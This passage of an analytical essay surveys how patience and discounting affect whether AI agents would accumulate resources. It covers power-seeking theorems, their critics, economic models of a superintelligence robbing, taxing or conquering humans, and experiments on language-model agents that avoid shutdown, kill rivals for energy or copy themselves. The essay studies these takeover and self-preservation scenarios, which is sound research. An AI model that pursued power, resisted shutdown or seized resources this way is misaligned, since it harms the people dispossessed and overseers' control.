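where sᵢ is the final state of region i. If Uᵢ is the same for every state, the agent is indifferent to that region. Human beings might live in such a region.

The proofs use what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch. This is a plan that needs some resources to carry out but gives them all back and produces something extra. For example, it takes energy to make solar panels, but the panels later return more energy than that. They prove three theorems about a region to which the agent is indifferent, or nearly so:

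- If a cheap lunch is available there and needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
- If those resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.
- The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, provided that it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

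They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently scrambled. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Scrambling a bit releases one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one. Suppose the agent's own region has ten 0s, and a region it doesn't care about has ten bits of any kind. The agent scrambles all ten bits in the second region and uses the energy to turn its own 0s into 1s. If it also cared about the second region, it would set some bits there to 1 but still scramble almost all the others.

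In this example the agent takes everything but does not hoard, because it uses the energy. People living in the second region may be harmed either way, but the distinction matters for predicting what an agent would do with ore. Under the theorems, the agent has a reason to collect useful resources but no reason to store them unused.

The model also has no discount rate. Utility depends only on the final state, so a plan that takes a thousand years to return more resources than it uses is as good as one that takes a day. With discounting, fewer plans would be worth the resources they use, just as fewer oil wells are worth drilling at a high discount rate. Patience therefore makes more resources worth collecting, at least for an agent that can't borrow.

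Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who think a superintelligence would leave humans alone because there is far more energy in space. They note that each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so the agent would leave humans alone only if it found even this energy not worth the effort of taking. But the first two theorems apply only if the agent has the resources to spare. An agent with a limited number of robots might do better to send them all to the asteroid belt, at least until it had built more.

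### Turner and colleagues' definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve many different goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function states how much reward each state gives, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much discounted reward as possible. The power of a state s is

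POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s and V(s, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards. E means the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect the reward where it already is. The factor (1 − γ) / γ converts the remaining total into an average per step.

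In their main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. It can never leave the room it chooses or restart after shutting down. Each room has two places beyond its entrance. In the right-hand room, the agent can move between them or stay in either one. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one of them, so if it prefers the other, it has to keep leaving that place and coming back to it.

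Suppose each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutting down, the agent receives the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. In the right-hand room, it can choose the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average. In the left-hand room, the place where the agent can stay has a power between these two values, about 0.65 when γ is 0.1 and about 0.58 when γ is 0.99. Patience increases the right-hand room's advantage, but the ranking is the same for every γ between 0 and 1.

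The two main theorems generalize this example. They apply when one set of options contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling the states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. The right-hand room contains such a copy of the left-hand room.

Under the first theorem, the state with the larger set of options has at least as much power as the other for most reward functions. The second theorem applies when two actions lead to different regions that the agent can't reach in any other way. If the first region's options contain a copy of the second's, then entering the first region is optimal for at least as many reward functions as entering the second.

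Turner and colleagues use "most" in an unusual sense. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. For each assignment that makes the agent go left, swapping the rewards of matching places in the two rooms gives one that makes it go right, so at least as many assignments send the agent right as left. We can't infer from this count which rewards a designer would choose.

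Both theorems hold for any discount factor, including very impatient agents. With γ = 0 and independent random rewards, the agent is equally likely to prefer left or right, which is consistent with the theorem's claim.

Another theorem doesn't require the options' timing to match exactly, but it applies only to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. The time these agents take to reach a good place doesn't affect their average reward, so they tend to end up in whichever part of the environment offers more places to stay. In Turner and colleagues' example, the video game Pac-Man, the game ends and nothing changes after a ghost catches the player. A player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations, so most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive.

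Turner and colleagues also suggest that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This claim comes closest to the popular worry about patient AI, but it is a conjecture. They write that they do not yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking would take power from other agents.

Seeking power can also be the wrong choice for most goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example with rewards drawn at random in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time. Power measures how well the agent would do on average across goals, so an action that helps greatly with a few goals can lead to more power even if the alternative is better for most.

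### When an agent should wait for more options

The theorems that hold for every γ require the options to match step for step, and they usually don't if the agent has to wait for the larger set. A small example, not from Turner and colleagues, shows how patience then matters. Suppose an agent has some steel. It can build a shed (A) now, or leave the steel unused for one step and then build either a bridge (B) or a ship (C). Whatever it builds gives the same reward at every later step, and unused steel gives no reward.

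Let the rewards for A, B and C be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Waiting is better when

γ × max(B, C) > A.

The larger of B and C is 2/3 on average, so the probability that waiting is better is 2γ/3. This is 1/3 for an agent with γ = 0.5 and 3/5 for one with γ = 0.9. Even a perfectly patient agent (γ = 1) should wait only 2/3 of the time. Waiting is more likely than not to be better only if γ is above 0.75.

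If each step is a year, γ = 0.75 means a discount rate of 33%, so almost any investor would be patient enough. But if the steel had to stay unused for ten years, the threshold would be a discount rate of about 2.9%. The probability that an agent should then wait is about 60% if it discounts at 1% and about 41% if it discounts at 5%. More options can make up for less patience. If the agent that discounts at 5% could choose from ten projects instead of two after the ten years, the probability should rise to about 56%.

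The result also depends on the agent giving up reward while it waits. Suppose instead that the unused steel gives a random reward during the single step of waiting, perhaps because it can serve as a temporary barrier. The probability that waiting is better becomes 1/2 + γ/6, which is above one half for any γ above 0, so even a very impatient agent would tend to keep its options open.

Turnpike theory, which Turner and colleagues mention as a precursor of their work, is economists' account of why different goals lead to similar paths. It is named after the way drivers with different destinations use the same motorway for most of a long journey. In a typical model, a planner with many years to prepare first builds up whatever mix of capital grows fastest, almost regardless of which goods it wants in the end, and switches to those goods later. A distant goal therefore gives the planner a reason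 to accumulate capital, but the capital stays in use throughout.

### Why useful resources may not be worth pursuing

Something can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of a billion dollars, which would help with many of Gallow's goals, but trying to earn it would take too much time and would probably fail. Gallow therefore rejects Bostrom's inference from the claim that resources would help many agents to the claim that many agents would probably pursue them.

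Gallow argues that the downsides of acquiring resources depend on what an agent wants, so the claim that a superintelligence would face smaller downsides than we do assumes something about its desires. If an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources will only make you wait longer. A more patient agent would mind the delay less, but it would still have no reason to hoard unless it gained something by doing so.

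Gallow then tests the thesis with an agent whose desires are random, meaning that each way the world could turn out gets its own independent value. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one gives it more resources. Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to leave less to chance, to keep their current desires and to choose actions that give them more choices later, but that they have no general bias towards acquiring resources.

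The bias towards later choices resembles the steel example. In a game that Gallow calls "Take or Wait?", the agent sees one prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With no discounting and three prizes of independent random value, the first is the best a third of the time, so the probability that the agent should wait is 2/3, the same as in the steel example when γ is 1.

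But having more choices doesn't necessarily make an agent safe or rich. Suppose an agent can either stop now and be sure to survive, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stop.

The weakest part of Gallow's model is probably the assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated. An agent that wants paperclips values every outcome that contains a lot of them, so a stock of metal would help it in a wide range of situations. If every outcome has its own random value, the agent loses much of this reason to want metal. An agent that makes only one choice also has no later occasion to use the resources. For goals that people would actually give an AI system, the bias towards resources may well be stronger than Gallow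 finds. The point about costs still stands, because even a useful resource may cost more than it is worth to the agent.

### Thorstad and the Dreamland problem

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the same two claims and distinguishes both from a stronger one, that AI agents would pursue resources so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. An argument that AI agents would cause a catastrophe has to establish this stronger claim. Thorstad points out that most people want money but very few would rob a bank for it, because people also care about other things.

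Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not support this stronger claim. An agent can avoid shutdown without taking anything from anyone, and an agent well placed to achieve its goals may have a benign goal, such as saving the whales.

Thorstad's most original objection uses the theorems to reach an absurd result. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state in the two-room example with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other, but it can never leave. Nothing outside Dreamland changes, and each state is a harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. The second theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many reward functions as entering either room.

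If this result is right, we could easily make AI agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. A more plausible response is that the agent would see hardly any difference between counting one sheep and counting another, so it would treat all of Dreamland much like a single shutdown state. Thorstad is sympathetic to this response but points out that accepting it means giving up the method behind the theorems. If the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, then we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state either.

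The best defence of Turner and colleagues is probably to count only differences that affect the agent's rewards. Most tasks people give AI systems depend on what happens in the outside world. Dreamland offers almost no options for such tasks, while staying active offers many. It is therefore reasonable to expect agents with such tasks to avoid shutdown often, but this conclusion now depends on the agents' goals as well as on the theorem.

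The same problem affects predictions about stockpiles. An agent can arrange a thousand numbered metal bars in far more ways than ten. If it doesn't care how the bars are arranged, the extra arrangements give it no reason to collect more. It has a reason only if it can use the metal for something it values or exchange it for something else.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about which reward functions are likely from which ones are possible. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have turned out that way. Turner and colleagues accept that some reward functions may be more likely than others.

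A defender could answer that AI training often goes wrong. Thorstad agrees that it sometimes does, but doubts that the errors would be large enough to make an agent accept human disempowerment to reach its goals. As evidence, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model may act differently when it has a real task and real tools.

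### What a market would change

The economic models and the theorems are about different situations:

| | Hotelling's mine owners | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Yes, they depend on supply and demand | None | None |
| Rival owners | Many, each too small to affect the price | At most part of a region's state | None |
| Trade | Owners can sell, lend and borrow | At most one way of getting resources from a region | None |
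| What the agent holds | Ore or money | Resources that make actions possible | A position from which it can reach other states |
| What patience changes | How much an owner saves, but not when the ore sells if the owner can lend | Nothing, because only the final state counts | Nothing in the two main theorems, but it can matter when more options take longer to reach |
| Prediction | Owners sell gradually as scarcity rent rises at the interest rate | The agent takes whatever more than pays for itself and helps with its goals | Most reward functions favour keeping options open |

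Without a market, a resource is worth only what its owner can do with it, and an agent that gives up its steel can no longer do any project that needs steel. A market lets the agent sell the steel, buy something else, and buy steel again later, as the patient mine owner could with ore.

Adding trade to the steel example removes the reason to wait. Suppose a shed, a bridge and a ship all sell for the same price and exchanging them costs nothing. The agent can build the shed now, collect its reward for one step and then exchange it for whichever of the other two it prefers. This is at least as good as leaving the steel unused for a step and then building that bridge or ship. The probability that waiting is strictly better falls from 2γ/3 to zero, however patient the agent is.

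The agent that wants 32 paperclips would also behave differently. Bostrom imagines it acquiring more resources to keep checking its work. If it owned a pile of ore and could trade, it would probably sell the ore to buy better measuring equipment. It might never stop accumulating resources, but it would have little reason to keep the ore.

Agents that can trade still have an incentive to become rich. An agent with 2 million dollars can set aside 1 million and do anything an agent with 1 million can do. Its options therefore contain a copy of the poorer agent's options, so by the reasoning behind the first theorem it should have at least as much power for most reward functions, whether or not it is patient. This is an inference from the theorem, which was not designed for markets. It gives reason to expect that many agents would find wealth useful, but not that they would keep metal or land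 from sale. Getting rich also takes time, so an agent's patience would still affect how much it would give up to become rich.

Keeping the resource itself makes more sense if the agent may be unable to buy it back. For example, if it sells the last known deposit of a rare metal, the buyers might use it up. An agent might also keep the metal because a rival would use it against the agent, or because the agent owns so much that selling would sharply lower the price. These reasons depend on how the market works and who else is in it, so we can't infer from the theorems how common they would be.

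An agent in a market also has to prefer trading to taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent to trade and cooperate only as long as this brings in more than force or other means would. They think an agent much more powerful than all of humanity would probably take resources instead of trading for them, unless it cared about what happened to the people it took them from.

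## A superintelligence that can take, trade or wait

In an early exchange on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, one commenter wanted designers to build a high discount rate into every AI system. The commenter wrote that agents with very low discount rates are "extremely difficult to control through market incentives". The commenter argued that killing such agents would be the only effective option, and that the situation would be very unstable because the agents would know this. Another commenter replied that market incentives were a poor way to control a machine in any case, because it would soon hold all the bargaining chips. The first answered that an impatient machine would spend its chips instead of investing them.

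Both had a point. A patient machine would tend to collect the chips, like the patient saver who owns half of all wealth after 153 years, and an impatient one would not. But the second commenter added that a powerful enough machine would probably get its way whatever its discount rate. If a machine can take what it wants, impatience may even make it more dangerous, because an impatient machine has little reason to leave anything for next year.

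### Why a thief might leave something behind

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that patience would restrain a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans. The superintelligence in Thompson's model gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own.

The superintelligence buys its zinc as long as a government can punish theft and loses less by punishing it than by letting it pass. Thompson then considers a version in which no one can punish theft. There are several superintelligences, and each can take whatever it likes in its own area but nothing from the others. If one takes all the zinc, people move part of their production to a rival's area and never return. It can instead skim, taking so little that people stay.

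Let S be what the superintelligence gets by taking everything, T what it gets each period by skimming, and s what it gets each period after people have left. Thompson assumes that S is larger than T and T is larger than s. With a discount factor γ, the superintelligence skims if

γ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

The condition is easier to understand as an investment. Suppose taking everything brings in 100 now but only 10 a year after people leave, while skimming brings in 30 every year. Skimming then gives up 70 now for 20 more in every later year, a return of about 29%. The superintelligence should skim if its discount rate is lower than this, as almost any investor's would be.

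Thompson then removes the rivals, so that a single superintelligence rules everyone and nobody can leave. The condition is the same, but for a different reason. People who have lost everything produce less afterwards, so a patient ruler taxes them instead of robbing them. It might even commit to a fixed tax schedule, if people would then produce enough extra to make up for what it could no longer take.

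This kind of safety is fairly grim, because a superintelligence that nobody can punish never trades in these versions, with or without rivals. Taking some zinc for free is better for it than paying. Thompson applies the same reasoning to enslavement, and expects a patient owner to provide food, healthcare and education only as far as they raise output.

### What the restraint depends on

The 29% return depends on people producing a new batch of zinc every year. If each batch took 30 years, the superintelligence would skim only if it discounted at less than about 0.8% a year. Thompson expects it to be patient because software can have backups and has no natural lifespan. But it could still lose its territory to a rival, so although rivals give people somewhere to go, they also give each ruler a reason to take resources sooner. With yearly batches and a 22% chance of such a loss each year,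 a superintelligence that discounted at 1% should take everything immediately.

Moving away helps people only if the rival superintelligence takes less. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. People would gain nothing by moving if all the superintelligences were equally greedy or agreed not to compete.

The model also assumes that the superintelligence gets less after a theft than it would by skimming or taxing. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage. Even if the superintelligence could make zinc better than people can, its computing power might be more useful for something like interstellar engineering, so it would leave zinc production to them. But if it could use the seized land and machines to produce 30 a year with little effort, it would lose nothing by taking everything, however patient it was.

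The model also makes the less obvious assumption that the superintelligence has nowhere else to invest. If it could put the extra 70 into factories that return 35% a year, they would bring in 24.5 a year, which is more than the 20 it gives up. Even a perfectly patient superintelligence should then take everything. As with the mine owner who can lend, the return on other investments matters more than patience. A superintelligence would probably have its best investment opportunities early, while it was still building its first factories, so people might be least safe then.

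In this model, exhaustible resources are less protected than work. People whose zinc has been taken may stop producing more, but ore stays in the ground whoever owns it, and its owners can't move a deposit to a rival's territory. A superintelligence that did its own mining could therefore seize every deposit without reducing its later income. Thompson doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from the model, in which people are safe only because they will produce something later.

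### Paying for zinc before it exists

Thompson's last version gives the superintelligence a single chance to deal with people, so it has no future taxes to protect. It draws on the economist Peter Leeson's work about bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People first choose how much zinc to produce. If they produce a lot, the superintelligence takes it all. If they produce only enough for themselves, there is little worth stealing, and the superintelligence can either ignore them or pay them in advance to produce more.

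People keep their side of the bargain because the superintelligence would otherwise recover the debt by taking whatever they had. It pays in advance if the discounted value of the later delivery is at least the value of ignoring people and doing something else. If the deal is worth 100 on delivery and the alternative is worth 80 now, the superintelligence should pay for delivery in one year if its discount rate is at most 25% a year. For delivery in ten years, the rate has to be at most about 2.3%.

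This is the only version in which a superintelligence beyond punishment buys anything, and its patience makes the purchase worthwhile. But the result depends on there being too little to gain from robbing poor people. That is plausible if all they have is a little zinc, but much less plausible if they live on land that the superintelligence wants. The result also requires that the superintelligence can't force them to work, since otherwise it would not need to pay.

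Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if the superintelligence is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. The examples with land and factories suggest that this is too optimistic, because a patient superintelligence may still take everything if it has a better use for what people own.

### The price of a little sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, makes this objection on a larger scale. He disagrees with people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. A superintelligence that built a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that collects all its light, would lose only about 0.000000045% of that light by leaving a hole for Earth. Yudkowsky argues that it still would not leave the hole, just as the French businessman Bernard Arnault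 would not send you $77, about the same fraction of his $170 billion, merely because he is rich.

Selling something to the superintelligence may not help either. Arnault would pay you $77 for a cookie only if he valued it that highly and had no cheaper way to get one.

Economists might answer that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky agrees and gives an example in which two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes more of the buns, Sylvania makes more of the hot dogs, and they trade, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

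This comparison considers only trading and leaving each other alone. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If seizing Sylvania's farmland would save it five, even after accounting for the war, it would do better to seize the land. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still do useful work when cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay. Thompson's defence of the zinc makers has the same weakness, because people may be worth employing and still be worth less to the superintelligence than the land and sunlight they use.

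Yudkowsky also has to explain why any superintelligence would want all the sunlight. The essay's simpler answer is that companies would keep building AI systems until one wanted it all. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This argument has little to do with patience. It also has little to do with hoarding, because the superintelligence would use the light as it arrived.

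Patience does matter if taking Earth involves heavy losses. In Thompson's model, theft brings a quick gain and a lasting loss. A war might instead bring a large loss at the start and a gain in every later year. The table compares the present values of two such choices for a superintelligence that has no other investments.

| Discount rate | Take all the zinc: gain 70 now, lose 20 a year | Fight a war: lose 1,000 now, gain 20 a year |
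|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1,930 | +1,000 |
| 5% | −330 | −600 |
| 40% | +20 | −950 |

Of the three agents, the most impatient robs people but doesn't fight for their land, while the most patient taxes them until it is ready to fight. The middle one, which discounts at 5%, does neither, so making an AI either more or less patient could make it more dangerous. A lower discount rate favours projects that need a large investment up front, such as drilling an oil well or, in this case, conquest.

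### Replies to the sunlight argument

Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much a superintelligence would risk by using force. One argued that if it killed people for their atoms, it would have to deal with resistance, overcome whatever laws protected people, and look violent and untrustworthy to other AIs, all for material it could easily find elsewhere. Another answered that it might secretly build microscopic weapons and win within days, before anyone could resist. The first commenter thought such technology would probably develop gradually and spread, leaving time to build defences. The risk therefore depends largely on how far one system could get ahead of everyone else, a question the essay leaves open.

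Others hoped that a superintelligence would care about people a little, which might be enough because sparing them would take so little of its resources. They noted that Arnault has given money to charity, around $100 million by one commenter's count. Yudkowsky had replied to a similar point that Arnault would run out of money before buying even three billion things at $77 each, and there are many more things than that to buy. This reply seems too quick, because people already exist and are asking to keep what they have, unlike a random item for sale. But a little care might still not be enough, since an AI willing to give up only a tiny share of its resources to keep people alive would not build them a new habitat if other AIs were taking Earth apart.

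One reply works only if the superintelligence is very patient. It may someday meet superintelligences from elsewhere, which might distrust one that had killed its creators. The commenter who suggested this compared humanity to an inherited artwork that costs $1 a year to store and might eventually find a buyer. If the buyer came after 1,000 years, an owner with a 1% discount rate would have to sell the artwork for about $2.1 million to justify storing it. At 0.1%, the price would only have to be about $1,700. A superintelligence that reasoned this way would be keeping humanity partly as an investment, and people may not want to live like that.

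### Property and contracts for AI

Rich countries usually trade with poor ones instead of invading them, partly because they have something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to give AI systems something to lose as well. They consider systems of roughly human ability that pursue goals people do not want. They argue that under today's law, people and such systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although the fight would be very damaging.

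Their remedy is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can. People and AIs could then make many small trades over a long period. Salib and Goldstein expect this to keep the peace, as economic ties tend to do between countries, because trade brings in far more than war does.

Patience matters here as Thompson describes. If an attack would bring an AI 60 once and trade would bring it 5 a year, it should keep the peace as long as it discounts the future at less than about 8% a year. An AI that can't own anything gets nothing from trade, so it has no reason to hold back, however patient it is. People likewise have less reason to shut down an AI they profit from.

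Property rights would also reduce hoarding in the narrower sense, because an AI that can hold deposits and enforce its loans in court has no special reason to store metal. But a patient AI could still accumulate wealth, and after a century or two it may own so much that people have little left to offer it, as the second LessWrong commenter worried. By then it may also be able to ignore the courts. The proposal therefore seems more useful while people and AIs are roughly matched than for dealing with Thompson's superintelligence.

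### Waiting for a colder universe

A superintelligence that already controls everything within reach has nobody to trade with or rob, but it still has to decide when to use its resources. Sandberg and colleagues propose that it should lie dormant until the universe is colder. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot season.

Waiting saves energy because erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures. Landauer's principle, a law of physics, sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at kT ln 2, where k is a constant and T is the temperature, here that of the background radiation that fills space. A computer can avoid most erasing by running its calculations reversibly, but it still has to erase information whenever it corrects an error. If each joule can eventually power 10^30 times as many erasures as it can now, the mass of Earth,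 turned into energy and used late enough, could power more computation than the observable universe could today.

The gain from waiting is enormous, but it takes 1.4 trillion years, so it averages only about 0.000000005% a year. An agent that discounts the future at even a millionth of a percent a year should therefore use its energy now.

A civilization that can pause would not feel the wait, but others could rob it while it is paused. The wait is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of losing the energy stays below about one in 20 billion. Sandberg and colleagues suggest leaving automatic guards behind, with spare copies, to keep out invaders and stop younger civilizations from spreading. The civilization could also threaten to destroy its own stores, so that an invader would gain nothing. Even this very passive plan therefore begins with a rapid expansion and continues with a trillion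 years of policing.

### Why there may be no need to wait

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physics behind the plan. Erasing information moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer. Sandberg and colleagues assume this entropy has to go into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the radiation is colder. But a civilization could put it into matter it controls.

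The universe today is full of objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasing and leave the entropy in the cold one, without using the background radiation. Each object can absorb only so much more entropy before it reaches its maximum, and each bit of this spare capacity lets a civilization erase one bit of error. This ratio will be the same in a trillion years, so a civilization loses nothing by starting immediately.

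Waiting would pay only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Its matter would then be equally warm throughout, and the only difference left would be with the background. If its temperature is R times that of the background, the number of erasures it can still do is proportional to

R − 1 − ln R.

At R = 10 this is about 6.7, and at R = 100 it is about 94. A civilization that acts when its matter is ten times as warm as the background, and then uses further cooling as it comes, gets barely more than 6.7. One that waits until the background is ten times colder gets about 94. Here Sandberg and colleagues are right that waiting helps, but only at the very end.

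Even then, a civilization with spare matter could postpone the wait. It could build an insulated box, trap some of today's background radiation inside, and use the box as one more object to run an engine against. It could repeat this whenever it found more matter. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is another reason to take control of as much of it as possible, including matter that is cold, inert and otherwise useless.

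Their objection seems convincing, at least for the present universe. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized the original argument fairly. They admit that their own model treats the far future crudely, and that the reason to wait might disappear in a more realistic one.

A patient civilization would still have a reason to work slowly. Bennett and colleagues note that computers lose energy to something like friction, and that each operation loses less if it takes longer. If energy is scarcer than hardware, the best plan is to run everything at a moderate speed, because errors pile up if it runs too slowly. Like the patient agent that uses a hundredth of its stock at each step instead of a tenth, such a civilization would use its energy slowly rather than store it all.

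The two accounts also have different implications for anyone living near a star. Sandberg and colleagues' sleepers could let the stars burn, because a typical star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its lifetime. If Bennett and colleagues are right, starlight is useful today, and a superintelligence would have no reason to waste it while waiting.

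## Language-model agents tested on patience and resources

Thompson's superintelligence and a mine owner who cannot lend would both act differently if they were patient. Researchers can't observe either, but they can observe the many AI agents that already exist. Most of these are language models, systems trained to predict and write text, with tools that let them act. Researchers have asked such models whether they would take money now or wait for more, and have put them in charge of energy, fish and vending machines. The models' stated patience changes a lot with the wording of the question. When agents keep resources, their instructions usually explain it at least as well as patience does.

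### Discounting during training

A designer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning chooses a discount factor γ, which determines how strongly a later reward changes the agent's behavior during training. The finished model doesn't use γ when deciding whether to sell a stock of metal this year or next.

In training, a step may be as short as one word. At γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 1,000 words later counts for about 0.004% of its full value, so the model would learn very little from it. The same model could still give patient advice about pensions, because it has read what people write about them.

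Even an advanced AI that cared about calendar time might not care about it consistently. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that if an AI knew that its later self would disagree with it, it could not automatically trust that self to carry out its plans.

A constant discount rate rules out such disagreements. But suppose an agent multiplies the value of a benefit t years away by 1 / (1 + 0.05t), and owns metal it could sell for 100 in 20 years or for 140 in 30 years. These sums are worth 50 and 56 today, so it plans to wait 30 years. In year 20, it can have 100 immediately, while the 140 is worth only about 93, so it sells, against its original plan.

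An agent that foresaw this might lock the metal in a vault that its later self couldn't open for 30 years. It would then be keeping the metal off the market because it didn't trust itself. If it could lend, it could instead buy a 30-year bond that it couldn't sell early, and leave the metal for others.

### Money now or money later

Psychologists often measure patience with a questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave this questionnaire to language models. In the usual scoring, a person values an amount A that arrives in D days at A/(1 + kD), where a higher k means less patience. The models' k was below 0.005, between a third and an eighth of the human figure of about 0.013.

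*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with much smaller sums. A typical choice was between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. Each model saw a list of eight questions and named the first one at which it would rather wait. The possible answers correspond to discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95 over the four weeks.

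The table shows these results on a common measure, assuming that the four-week discount factors would compound at the same rate for six months.

| Who is choosing | Value today of $100 in six months |
|---|---|
| Investor who discounts at 5% a year | $98 |
| Models tested by Rios-Sialer and colleagues | $56 to $77 |
| People in the same comparison | $30 |
| Most patient answer possible in the test by Mazyaki and colleagues | $72 |
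| Least patient answer possible in that test | $5 |

The models therefore appear more patient than people but far less patient than an investor. We learn little from either test about the differences in patience that matter to a mine owner. For example, an agent that discounts at 1% a year and one that discounts at 90% would both choose 20 cents in four weeks over 19 cents now.

Mazyaki and colleagues also told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only two, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, changed their answers nearly as much as the test allowed. Both waited longer when told they were a finance minister and took money sooner when told to imagine a national disaster. They favoured the future when given the role of an AI. Telling a model it was a person in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference.

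Some of the other models hardly seemed to be choosing. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, while the smaller Llama model's answers to the same question varied widely. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think about the future. These are older models, but newer work has found similar problems. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models sums of up to about $85 and varied the delay and the reward for waiting. Most models, including several that reason step by step before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward grew.

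Step-by-step reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect on patience either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that it made a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) less patient, but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

They also tested whether models could take a deadline into account. A model chose between an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and one that paid at least $100,000 in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the smaller payment would come in time. Their main model, the small Qwen3-4B, chose the payment that would come too late about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and raising the later payment to $500,000 made almost no difference.

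Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered correctly at least 95% of the time. Some smaller Claude models reached that score using a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines. A weak model that picks the ten-year investment may therefore look patient only because it ignored the deadline.

Researchers can also change a model's apparent patience without changing the question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, which multiplied the odds that it would prefer a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger changes made its writing worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the technique to financial advice. A user asks whether to take an offer now or later, with 768 combinations of sums and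 delays. The answers mostly reflect the model's assessment of what is good for the user, and a model that advises people to save may have no tendency to save anything itself.

Hadfield and Koh describe a similar disagreement about preferences more generally. Some experiments find that language models choose much like the agents in economics textbooks, including in choices about time, while others challenge whether the models have stable preferences. The tests of patience also involve no real money or waiting, so the answers are reasonable evidence of what a model would recommend but weaker evidence of what it would do with a stock of its own.

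### Agents that need energy to keep running

Simulations can at least show what agents do with resources. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid with patches of energy. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it died if it ran out. It could also share energy, kill other agents to take theirs, or use 150 units to copy itself.

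In one version, which used only GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced soon after their reserves allowed it, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. All the agents had the same model and initial instructions, so chance and local conditions probably explain much of the difference. In another version, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once energy was plentiful, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. In an example of an agent's full instructions and reply, the agent had 343 units and could see ten energy sources, but chose to stay where it was.

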